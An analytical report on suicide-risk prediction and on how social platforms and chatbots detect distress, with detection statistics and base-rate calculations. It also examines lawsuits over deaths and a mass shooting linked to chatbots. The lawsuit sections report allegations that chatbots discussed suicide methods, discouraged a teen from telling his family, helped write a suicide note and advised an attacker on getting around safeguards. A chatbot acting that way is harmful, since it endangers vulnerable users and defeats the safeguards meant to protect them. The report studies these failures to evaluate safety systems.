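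The announcement gives the model's sensitivity but not its false positive rate, so readers cannot tell how informative the flags were. A model that flagged 75% of all weeks at random would also catch 75% of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of participants attempt suicide in a given week. If the model wrongly flags 5% of the other weeks, its likelihood ratio is 15 and about 13% of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 25%, the ratio is 3 and about 3% are correct. Only the first result would be a major advance on existing scores.

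### What would settle the dispute

The Harvard participants answered more than 77,000 surveys, and researchers could remove some of them to test how much changing risk limits prediction. They could build one model with all the surveys, another with one survey a day and a third with one a week, then test all three on the same attempts. If changing risk is a major limit, the likelihood ratio for the next day should rise steeply as surveys become more frequent. If it hardly rises, more frequent surveys would do little to improve prediction, and the remaining uncertainty comes either from chance or from things the surveys don't ask about.

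Researchers should also measure how tightly attempts cluster in time. They could rank every day of every participant by predicted risk, using only information available beforehand, and report what share of attempts fell on the highest-ranked days. The table shows what different results would mean in a group with a 16% yearly risk, if the highest-ranked days contained half of all attempts.

| Half of all acts fall on | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an act on a flagged day |
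|---|---|---|
| The worst 5% of days | About 10 | 0.5% |
| The worst 1% of days | About 50 | 2.3% |
| The worst 0.1% of days | About 500 | 19% |

If the truth is near the first row, attempts are too rare for anyone to predict the day of one, and clinics should use frequent measurement mainly to decide whom to support. If it is near the last row, a flag would justify a visit that evening. A poor result could mean either that attempts are spread out over time or that the model is weak. Comparing several models on the same data would help to show which.

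Larger datasets that combine lasting traits with daily states are starting to appear. In *Dynamic prediction of inpatient self-harm and suicide attempts using machine learning*, Kyron, McCullough and colleagues combined admission data with daily self-reports for more than 17,500 psychiatric patients. This is the right kind of comparison, although a ward differs from ordinary life because staff watch patients closely and can step in. Lundberg and colleagues think the strongest evidence would come from predictions registered before the outcomes happen, or from contests between many teams using the same data. Registering a forecast for each patient each day, and counting every false alarm, would show whether fresh information improves a flag more than a shorter forecast period weakens it.

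## What social platforms and chatbots can detect in what people write

Researchers who want current information about someone's state usually have to ask for it, and people often stop answering. Social platforms and chatbot companies have less need to ask, because people write to friends and chatbots at all hours. But the companies have only what people choose to write and rarely learn what happens to them afterward, so nearly all the published evidence is about detection rather than forecasting.

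### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, launched a free Twitter plug-in called Radar. People signed up to monitor other users' accounts, and the software searched those accounts' tweets for a list of keywords and phrases. When it found a match, it emailed the tweet to the person who had signed up, with a link to guidance on offering support.

Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days and closed it for good in March 2015. The app had monitored people without telling them or asking for their consent, and critics pointed out that bullies could use it as easily as friends could. According to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, some people said it made those with mental health problems feel more vulnerable.

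The charity had drawn on a 2013 study that found that rates of tweets from people judged to be at risk were associated with suicide rates. The study is weak support for Radar, because a link between two rates does not show that a particular person who tweets a listed phrase is in danger.

Critics also feared that people would censor their own tweets. If they did, Radar would have had less to detect, and people who were struggling would have lost a place to talk. Any detector that people know about and distrust has the same problem.

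### How Facebook's system worked

Facebook expanded a much larger system in November 2017. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) explains that the company also started with keywords, which worked poorly because a student who complains that homework makes them want to kill themselves uses much the same words as someone in danger. In another account, Facebook (2018) says that an early machine-learning model still sent staff too many harmless posts and that the company had relatively few genuine examples for training.

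The later system worked in four steps:

1. Friends and relatives reported worrying posts, and trained staff decided whether each post expressed suicidal thoughts. Those decisions became the training labels.
2. One classifier learned which phrases were more common in posts that staff had judged suicidal. Another did the same for the comments under posts.
3. A further model combined these scores with other facts, such as the time of day and the day of the week.
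4. If the combined score was high enough, a member of staff reviewed the post and decided whether the person might need support.

Friends' comments were surprisingly useful for judging how urgent a post was. When someone was in imminent danger, friends tended to ask where they were. On less urgent posts, they more often offered to talk. The system therefore probably worked best for people whose friends had already noticed something, and worst for isolated people. Private conversations with a chatbot don't include comments from friends.

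The classifiers were trained on staff decisions, so a perfect one would reproduce the staff's judgement, including its mistakes. It would not learn which people later attempted suicide, because the training data did not include that.

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) describes how the company also used the software to choose the order in which staff reviewed posts that users had reported. This is a safer use of an imperfect score as long as staff get through the whole queue, because a wrong score then only delays a review.

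Fortune (2017) reported that first responders had checked on people more than 100 times in a month after Facebook's software detected suicidal intent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US* reports that about 3,500 people were reached in a year, and that Facebook did not scan posts from the European Union, where data protection law requires consent.

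These figures measure how often the system led to action, not how accurate it was. To measure accuracy, Facebook would have had to find out how many of those people were in danger and how many others in danger it had missed. Scientific American reported that the company would not say whether it would follow up with users to validate its algorithms, and that users could not opt out.

### What Meta does and publishes now

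Meta now scans posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Suicide prevention*, staff review what the software finds and contact emergency services if they think someone is in imminent danger. They did so more than 19,000 times worldwide in 2025, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). The company is also building a way to alert emergency services based on conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI.

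The number of referrals is several times the 3,500 people reached in 2018, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The software may have become better at finding people in danger or expanded to more languages and countries, or staff may have become more willing to call for help. Meta has not published enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

Meta's regular statistics on suicide and self-injury, published in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, cover how common rule-breaking content is, how much of it Meta acted on, how much Meta found before anyone reported it, and how much users appealed or Meta restored. PhoneArena's *Meta launches Thrive program to share signals about violating suicide content* reports that Meta acted on more than 12 million items between April and June 2024. Through Thrive, Meta also exchanges signals about such content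 with Snap and TikTok.

But a post by someone in danger often breaks no rule. Meta removes content that encourages suicide but allows people to write about their own suicidal thoughts, so a plea for help may never appear in these statistics. One account could also be counted a thousand times if it posts a thousand images glorifying self-harm.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also gives the precision of its enforcement, meaning the share of its actions on content that were correct, as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures cover all of Meta's rules. Meta does not publish the share of people flagged for suicide risk who were in danger.

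### Labels from annotators

Academic researchers publish far more about accuracy, but their labels have the same weakness as Facebook's. They typically collect public posts, ask annotators to judge the risk in each one, and test whether software gives the same answers.

CRADLE Bench is a collection of Reddit posts about mental health that annotators labelled for risk. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) used part of it to test a safety system for chatbots. The system flagged 88% of the posts that annotators had judged risky (its sensitivity) and correctly left 94% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Those are good results for detection, but the annotators had only the posts, so they could not know whether a writer attempted suicide that night or felt better by morning.

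Researchers also fill these collections with a much higher share of risky posts than a platform would normally receive. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42% of the posts in SDCNL, another set from Reddit, are in suicidal categories. On CRADLE Bench, 90% of the system's flags were correct. If only one post in 100 were risky, about 13% of its flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

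### When the signs are spread over a conversation

Wang and colleagues built SuiChat-CN from 258,228 messages in 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. Software searched the messages for 3,508 warning words and phrases. Because a single group-chat message is often hard to interpret, the software combined each suspicious message with messages before and after it. This produced 13,312 segments, averaging 19 messages each. Annotators put each segment into one of six categories, including suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour and suicide attempts.

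In one of the chats, a user writes about dying, but a friend's reply makes clear that she has just lost a game. In another, a user writes only about wanting to "leave", and the surrounding messages about life having no meaning show that the word refers to death. A keyword filter would probably flag the first user and miss the second because it ignores context.

Indirect language like this was common. In a closer analysis of 442 warning words, 37.6% of the high-risk segments contained only implicit ones, such as slang, metaphors and sound-alike words. Users can also invent new terms faster than a company can list them.

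The team then tested language models on the first 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of each segment. The models could recognise harmless segments early, but they recognised segments about suicide attempts poorly until they had most of the conversation. This is worrying because those segments are among the most urgent. Even with complete segments, the accuracy of six leading models on this category ranged from 45% to 82%.

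The study's design probably accounts for some of the delay. Because each segment extends in both directions from a suspicious message, the first 30% often ends before that message appears. The software limited segments to 60 minutes before merging any that overlapped, so a late detection usually means a delay of minutes. That could still matter in a crisis, but the study provides no evidence about signs that build up over days.

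Context also helped less than these examples suggest. When the researchers removed everything except the suspicious message, GPT-5's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 72 to 69. The score of Seed-OSS-36B, the best model in this test, fell from 77 to 71. A few models did slightly better without context. The full conversation is worth using, but a single message often contains much of the information.

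Another reason the results may overstate real-world performance is that the annotators discarded ambiguous segments on which they could not agree. A company monitoring live conversations has to assess these hard cases too.

### Four layers of chatbot detection

A chatbot company can combine several kinds of detection. Suppose that on Wednesday night Ana tells a chatbot that she has not slept for two nights, and then that nothing will matter after tonight. She then asks a question that would look ordinary from anyone else. On Friday she starts a new chat.

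| Layer | Information used | What it could do for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message classifier | Each message alone | Flag an outright statement of intent, but not the final question |
| Conversation classifier | The new message and everything before it in the chat | Connect the final question to what she wrote earlier |
| Reasoning check | The flagged conversation and a written policy | Confirm the flag, or cancel it if she was joking or describing the past |
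| Memory across conversations | A note about earlier chats | Make Friday's replies more careful |

The reasoning check comes after a classifier because running a large model on every message is expensive. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement at Microsoft. Its system looks for risky behaviour by the chatbot, such as claiming to have emotions, rather than signs of risk in the user. On WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, a simple classifier reduced calls to the larger model by 97%.

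The saving has a price, because the larger model never receives a conversation that the classifier has missed. A reasoning check can therefore remove false alarms but cannot find more people. Areias and colleagues measured this trade-off on two sets of short texts:

| Test | Sensitivity without check | Sensitivity with check | False positive rate without check | False positive rate with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
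| Prompts written for AI models | 88.8% | 87.7% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Reddit posts about mental health | 89.0% | 88.1% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

The check lowered sensitivity by about one percentage point in both tests. It removed most of the false alarms among the prompts but only about a fifth of those among the Reddit posts, perhaps because people who write about their mental health often sound distressed even when they are not in danger.

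According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which then writes the reply.

### The Sword Health test

Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, ran the most detailed recent test of a conversation classifier. In their system, a small classifier processes the whole conversation each time the user writes. If it flags a risk of self-harm or harm to others, GPT-5 checks the flag against a policy. If GPT-5 confirms the flag, the system gives the chatbot instructions for a safe reply.

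The researchers used Reddit posts to create 200 fictional patients, and a language model played each of them in conversations with two chatbots. They ran the conversations with and without the safety system, which produced 662 different transcripts. Five psychologists shared the labelling, and a conversation counted as unsafe if at least one psychologist saw a risk that called for action.

In the 400 conversations where the system was on, it flagged 92% of the 264 unsafe ones and left 85% of the 136 safe ones unflagged. All of the roughly 20 false alarms were for harm to others. The system did no worse on conversations of 11 to 18 turns than on shorter ones, though only 47 conversations were longer than that.

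The system was worse at recognising when risk appeared. It flagged only 57% of the individual turns that a psychologist had marked as unsafe. The figure for whole conversations can be much higher, because one flag is enough to catch a conversation. If a conversation has three unsafe turns and the system has an independent 57% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 92% of the time.

| System's first flag, compared with the first psychologist's | Unsafe conversations | Share |
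|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 | 1.9% |
| Same turn | 146 | 55.3% |
| One turn later | 37 | 14.0% |
| Two or more turns later | 55 | 20.8% |
| Never | 21 | 8.0% |

In about a fifth of unsafe conversations, then, the chatbot wrote at least two replies without the safety instructions after the point when a psychologist would have wanted them added. This delay is a serious weakness if one of those replies answers a dangerous question.

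But the comparison is demanding, because the system had to match whichever psychologist flagged the conversation first. When more than one psychologist thought a conversation was unsafe, they chose the same turn only 61% of the time and were more than one turn apart 25% of the time. Many individual psychologists would also have looked late by this standard.

The system improved the chatbots' replies. The estimated chance that a psychologist would rate GPT-5's response to a risk as appropriate rose from 63% to 89%, and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Areias and colleagues did not test how false alarms affected safe conversations. They also acknowledge that simulated patients may not write as people do in a real crisis, and that the system does not track users across conversations.

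### Can software do the judging?

Companies update chatbots so often that clinicians cannot reread thousands of conversations after every change. VERA-MH, a public test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses a language model as the judge instead. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked whether that judge agrees with clinicians. (Bentley also led the Massachusetts comparison of risk scores with clinicians' ratings.)

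Language models played ten invented users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between an AI judge and the clinicians' majority view.

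This is good evidence that software can apply a clinical checklist consistently, but weaker evidence that it can be left to find dangerous replies on its own. Depending on the model used as judge, it missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that clinicians had put in the most harmful category.

The AI judge also gave the chatbots the worst rating in half of the conversations for failing to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. This is partly a failure of detection. A clinician who is unsure asks directly, and the answer is usually more informative than analyzing the earlier messages again.

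All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the checklist, which probably raised their agreement. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians rated single exchanges for concerning chatbot behaviour, and the correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41. The study also found that concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, so a test based on one message and one reply would miss some of it. However, the simulated users were told to provoke failures, which may account for part of the increase.

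VERA-MH, which tests chatbots with simulated users, is particularly weak on guarded users. Its designers told the simulated users how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of their openness matched the instructions only 37% of the time. A chatbot could therefore do well on the test without showing that it can recognise someone who is holding back.

### What safety summaries add

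None of the tests so far covers Ana's new chat on Friday. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry a short factual note from one conversation to later ones, are meant for this situation. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT.

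OpenAI did not publish the share of responses that were safe before the update, but the size of the gains sets an upper limit on it. The share cannot exceed 100% after the update, so a relative improvement of 50% means that at most two-thirds of the earlier responses were safe. For the 39% improvement, the limit is 72%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the limits are 50% and 61%. Either way, the earlier models often failed these tests, and readers cannot tell how often the updated ones still do.

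The company chose difficult cases, so these failure rates would not apply to ordinary use. The choice of cases has a large effect on the rates. In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that its models were over 95% reliable on another set of long conversations, also chosen to be challenging.

OpenAI also had the notes rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone for as long as OpenAI keeps it. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

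These results support using memory to make a chatbot more careful. OpenAI measured the chatbot's replies but did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of the step that triggers a note, so the results do not show how many people in danger the system detects.

### One correct flag in 110

Rarity causes false alarms for chatbots too. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a million people each have one conversation in a week, and the company uses a detector with the 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity that Areias and colleagues measured.

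| | Explicit signs of risk | No explicit signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,380 | 149,775 | 151,155 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 848,725 | 848,845 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

About one flag in 110 would be correct. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the company would wrongly flag about 180 million people a week. In practice, most people have more than one conversation, and each extra one adds a chance of a false alarm.

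This example is far too pessimistic, mainly because the safe conversations in the test were unusually hard to classify. They came from posts about mental health, and many of the fictional patients had symptoms of depression or anxiety. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet is much less likely to set off a false alarm. The example also combines a rate for suicide risk with false alarms that were all about harm to others.

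A more realistic calculation uses a separate false-alarm rate for each of the two kinds of user. Suppose 2% of the people without explicit signs have conversations as difficult as those in the test, and the detector wrongly flags 15% of them and one in 10,000 of the rest. (The 2% and the one in 10,000 are invented.) There would then be about 3,100 false alarms per million users, and 31% of flags would be correct.

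The system raised no false alarms for self-harm specifically, but that result comes from only 136 safe conversations and is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2%. For half of all flags to be correct in the example, the rate would have to be below 0.14%. To be reasonably confident of that, a company would need to run the detector on about 2,200 safe conversations without a single false alarm, and those conversations would have to resemble what people really write.

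OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its own measurements and accepts some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. As with risk scores, the acceptable number of false positives depends on what is done in response to a flag. Human review is hard at this scale. At Meta, staff check every chat that the software flags before the company alerts a supervising parent. If a company with 1.2 billion weekly users did the same, its staff would have over five million conversations to review each week, even by the more realistic calculation.

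### What people do not write

These figures leave out everyone whose messages contain no recognisable sign of risk. Some people hide their thoughts because they fear the response, as they may in phone surveys. Research reported in Scientific American found that people sometimes block friends who report their posts as possible suicide threats, which makes those friends less likely to report again.

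A novelist and a person in danger could write exactly the same scene about a character's last night. No classifier could distinguish them using that text alone, so a company can only flag both or neither. Flagging both is sensible if the result is a banner like Anthropic's, but would be hard to defend if the result is a call to the police. A chatbot could also ask the writer how they are feeling, although someone using fiction as a cover may not answer truthfully.

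Other people write nothing during a crisis, and a safety summary can help them afterwards only if they revealed something in an earlier chat. Silence is also a poor warning sign, because nearly everyone who stops using a chatbot for a day is busy with something else.

Better software should miss fewer people who use slang or hints, but it cannot recover information that a person never gave.

### From detection to forecasting

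Suppose a detector flagged everyone who expressed suicidal intent and nobody else. If one in 200 of those people attempted suicide within a week (an invented figure), 99.5% of the flags would be false alarms as forecasts of an attempt that week, even though every flag correctly identified someone who had expressed intent.

The detector could also miss many suicide attempts. At a rate of 0.15%, 1,500 in a million users would express intent, which implies 7.5 attempts among them. If one in 100,000 of the other users attempted suicide that week, there would be ten more attempts. Even a detector that caught every expression of intent would then have flagged only 43% of the people who made an attempt.

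No company has published the real numbers. Akpinar and colleagues point out that harm to users does not appear in the data a chatbot company collects, so they measure the chatbot's behaviour instead. This is a reasonable way to make chatbots safer and could reduce the harmful replies that companion apps give, but it does not help a company estimate whether a flagged user is in danger.

To measure how much a flag from its software multiplies the odds of a suicide attempt in the next day, week and month, a company would need permission from a large group of users to link their conversations to hospital and death records. The group would have to include users whom the software had not flagged. As in a study of phone surveys, researchers would also need the time of each attempt and a record of every response to a flag.

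Chatbot companies have enough users for such a study. At the hypothetical rate of one attempt in 200, researchers would need about 20,000 correctly flagged users, roughly 1% of the number who express intent to ChatGPT each week, to observe 100 attempts in a week. Getting consent would be harder, because few people would agree to link their private conversations to their medical records, and those who hide suicidal thoughts may be the least likely to agree.

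Meta already refers thousands of people to emergency services. As a simpler first step, it could ask first responders, where the law allows, whether they reached each person and whether that person was in danger, then publish the totals. These would show how often the software's most serious warnings were right, though not whom it had missed.

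## What deaths and attacks linked to chatbots show about thresholds

No company publishes what happens to the users it flags, so lawsuits and bereaved families are the public's main sources on what chatbot software recorded before a death. Three suicides and a mass shooting are documented well enough to compare. Lawyers choose the facts in a complaint to support a claim, so details from the lawsuits are allegations unless a company has confirmed them. Suicide also has several causes, and even a complete chat history could not show that a chatbot alone caused one.

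### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleges that he told one character he was thinking about suicide, and that in his last exchange with it, he spoke of coming home to it and it urged him to do so.

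A simple keyword filter could have caught the earlier messages, but it would probably have missed the last one, because talk of coming home seems harmless without the rest of the conversation. The app had no threshold for either, because it did not yet show a crisis message to users who wrote about suicide. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the death, and in October 2024 it announced a pop-up triggered by certain phrases.

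The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, so a trial is unlikely to test her allegations. Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 two months earlier. The service still runs, and its characters did worst in MIRROR-Eval.

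### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that he began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late autumn, and that it later gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out.

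OpenAI's moderation software gives each message and image a probability of containing self-harm content. By the Raines' count, it flagged 377 of the messages, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Even a 90% threshold would therefore have produced 23 warnings. Weekly flags rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April.

Adam went from a few dozen chats a day with ChatGPT in January to more than 300 in April. The number of his messages that the software flagged each week grew about as fast, so the share flagged may have changed little. A rule triggered by a rise in that share might have missed him, but one based on the weekly count, or on any single very high score, would have caught him.

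The Raines also allege that the software detected injuries in photographs their son sent in March and on 4 April, but gave his last photograph, which showed preparations for suicide, a self-harm score of 0%. If the software scored each image alone, it could not have used months of earlier messages to interpret the last one.

The *First Amended Complaint* contrasts this record with OpenAI's claim that its software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of all messages classified correctly, that figure is very little evidence that the software works. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a filter that flagged nothing would be about 99.95% accurate.

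It is less clear what the flags led to. The Raines say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm. Both accounts can be true, because software can score every message without anyone reading the scores. If that happened, OpenAI had a threshold for flagging a message but none for involving a person.

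OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

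His history is a good reason not to treat the chatbot as the only cause. But OpenAI's defence that the chatbot recommended help 100 times also makes it hard to argue that nobody could have detected the risk. OpenAI had no further step for a user who kept coming back in the same state.

The Raines' evidence about the replies is firmer because it comes from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but 73.5% in tests with several turns. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In December 2025, the family chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

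### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in early 2025, at 29. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry. RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'* reports that she was also seeing a therapist in person, and that her best friend found the chats on her laptop months after her death. The account comes from her mother, the writer Laura Reiley, rather than from a lawsuit.

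Reiley has written that in early November her daughter told the chatbot, Harry, that she planned to end her life after Thanksgiving, and that it urged her to reach out to someone. Her daughter did not tell her therapist. In December she told her parents that she was suicidal but also reassured them, and they did not know what she had told the chatbot.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's software flagged these chats. A flag could have changed ChatGPT's replies, but OpenAI had no way to alert her family. Axios reported in September 2025, after her death, that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Axios contrasted this with a human therapist's duty to report the danger.

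OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature now fills part of this gap, but people who hide suicidal thoughts from their families may well not nominate anyone.

### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge case concerns harm to others. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Mass shootings are far rarer than suicides and have different causes, so findings about one do not carry over to the other. The case is still useful because OpenAI has described the threshold it applied and how it changed that threshold.

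In June 2025, the attacker described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that an automated system flagged the posts and about a dozen employees debated them. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell Canadian police. The leaders decided the account did not meet their standard of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

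She then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

Police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They knew this history and OpenAI had her chats, but neither had both. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that Canadian and US law allowed OpenAI to report an emergency but did not require it to.

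*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government is suing the company and argues that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. After a call, police might have connected the chats with the guns, but they might also have visited again and found no reason to act.

By November 2026 there were 41 lawsuits. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One plaintiff compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California must protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with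 chatbots.

The public may soon learn more about what the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote to ChatGPT. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge has refused to keep the conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed. British Columbia's chief coroner has also ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

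OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures are a partial defence of the replies, but they also suggest that OpenAI could have looked for risk across messages by keeping a running total of each user's refusals. The attacker's total might have stood out, though the measure would be less useful if many harmless users, such as writers of violent fiction, also get hundreds of refusals.

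### OpenAI's criteria for calling the police

In the letter, O'Leary writes that OpenAI began working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" and has made its criteria more flexible. A user may now count as an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She writes that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

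OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the process:

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained staff read it in context, including any pattern over time. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. Investigators assess the more serious cases against structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

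The standard still uses the same two adjectives, but OpenAI now accepts less specific evidence that a case meets it. Neither document gives the structured criteria or the number of referrals, so outsiders cannot tell how much the threshold has changed. The standard covers only harm to others, not self-harm.

Imminence is a reasonable test for deciding whether to send police immediately, but a poor one for deciding whether to close a case. The attack came about eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means within a week, a reviewer who checked once, at a random time in those eight months, would have had about a 3% chance of checking in the final week. Someone who seems to pose a credible but not imminent risk therefore needs a second review. A ban makes that harder because it closes the account the company would have reviewed.

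The letter does not mention using the new criteria to review accounts that staff had already banned under the old ones. If OpenAI had done so when the criteria changed, it might have referred this account before February.

A lower threshold has drawbacks too. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes. Van Dort adds that a police visit can escalate into serious harm. She proposes that companies report serious threats to a tip line, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. That would take the decision away from companies, which have a commercial interest in it, but the experts would still need a threshold for involving the police.

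### Four kinds of failure

A safeguard can fail because there is no signal, the signal is below the threshold, or nobody acts on a signal above it. The chatbot itself can also raise the risk. Here, explicit statements of suicidal intent count as above any sensible threshold, even if the company had not set one.

| Failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| No signal | No case as a whole, but software allegedly gave Adam's last photograph a score of 0%, and OpenAI missed the attacker's second account |
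| Signal below the threshold | Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 |
| Signal above the threshold, but nobody outside the chat alerted | Setzer and Raine (both alleged), Rottenberg |
| Chatbot raised the risk | Setzer (alleged), Raine (alleged; OpenAI denies causing the death), Tumbler Ridge (alleged; OpenAI disputes it) |

The third failure is the most common in the suicide cases, and better prediction would not have fixed it. The companies needed a rule for what to do when a user kept expressing suicidal thoughts and advice to seek help had not worked.

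The evidence for the fourth failure varies. In Sophie's case, Axios notes that ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, though she asked it to help write her suicide note. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a magazine article that alleges, without identifying its sources, that ChatGPT advised the attacker on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the attacker's conversations selectively. The judge's order should make this easier to check.

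The Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Some of those mentions must come from messages urging him to get help, so the total alone does not show that the chatbot made him worse. The specific replies the family quotes are much stronger evidence.

If a chatbot does raise the risk, its company also has a forecasting problem that a hospital scoring risk from patient records does not, because the chatbot changes the user's state while the company is trying to predict it. Fixing the chatbot's replies is then more urgent than improving the forecast.

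### Was volatility the cause?

Volatility was probably not the main reason any of these safeguards failed. Adam's flags built up over four months, and the photographs from March and 4 April would have put him in a high-risk group on any day afterward. Sophie stated her intention about three months before she died. Sewell had also disclosed suicidal thoughts before his last conversation. A weekly check by someone able to act could have identified all three.

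Tumbler Ridge comes closer because the safeguard that failed was static. OpenAI made one assessment and relied on it for eight months. But no public evidence shows whether the attacker's intentions changed within days or hardened slowly.

Rapid change may have affected the timing of the suicides. According to the complaint, Adam had said he would die on 1 August, but he died 112 days earlier. Sophie had named a date in late November and died more than two months later. Anyone who used those dates to decide when to step in would have been too late for Adam and might have relaxed too soon with Sophie. When someone names a date, the sensible response is to offer help at once, which does not require knowing whether the date is right.

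These cases therefore give little support to the idea that changing risk defeats chatbot safeguards. They don't refute it either, because they became public through chat histories that families found or lawyers used. Someone whose first crisis lasts two hours and who writes nothing leaves no such history, and volatility would do the most damage in crises like that.

### Why four cases cannot give an error rate

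All four cases became known because someone died. A researcher calculating how often a flag is wrong also needs to know about the people who triggered similar flags but did not go on to harm themselves or anyone else.

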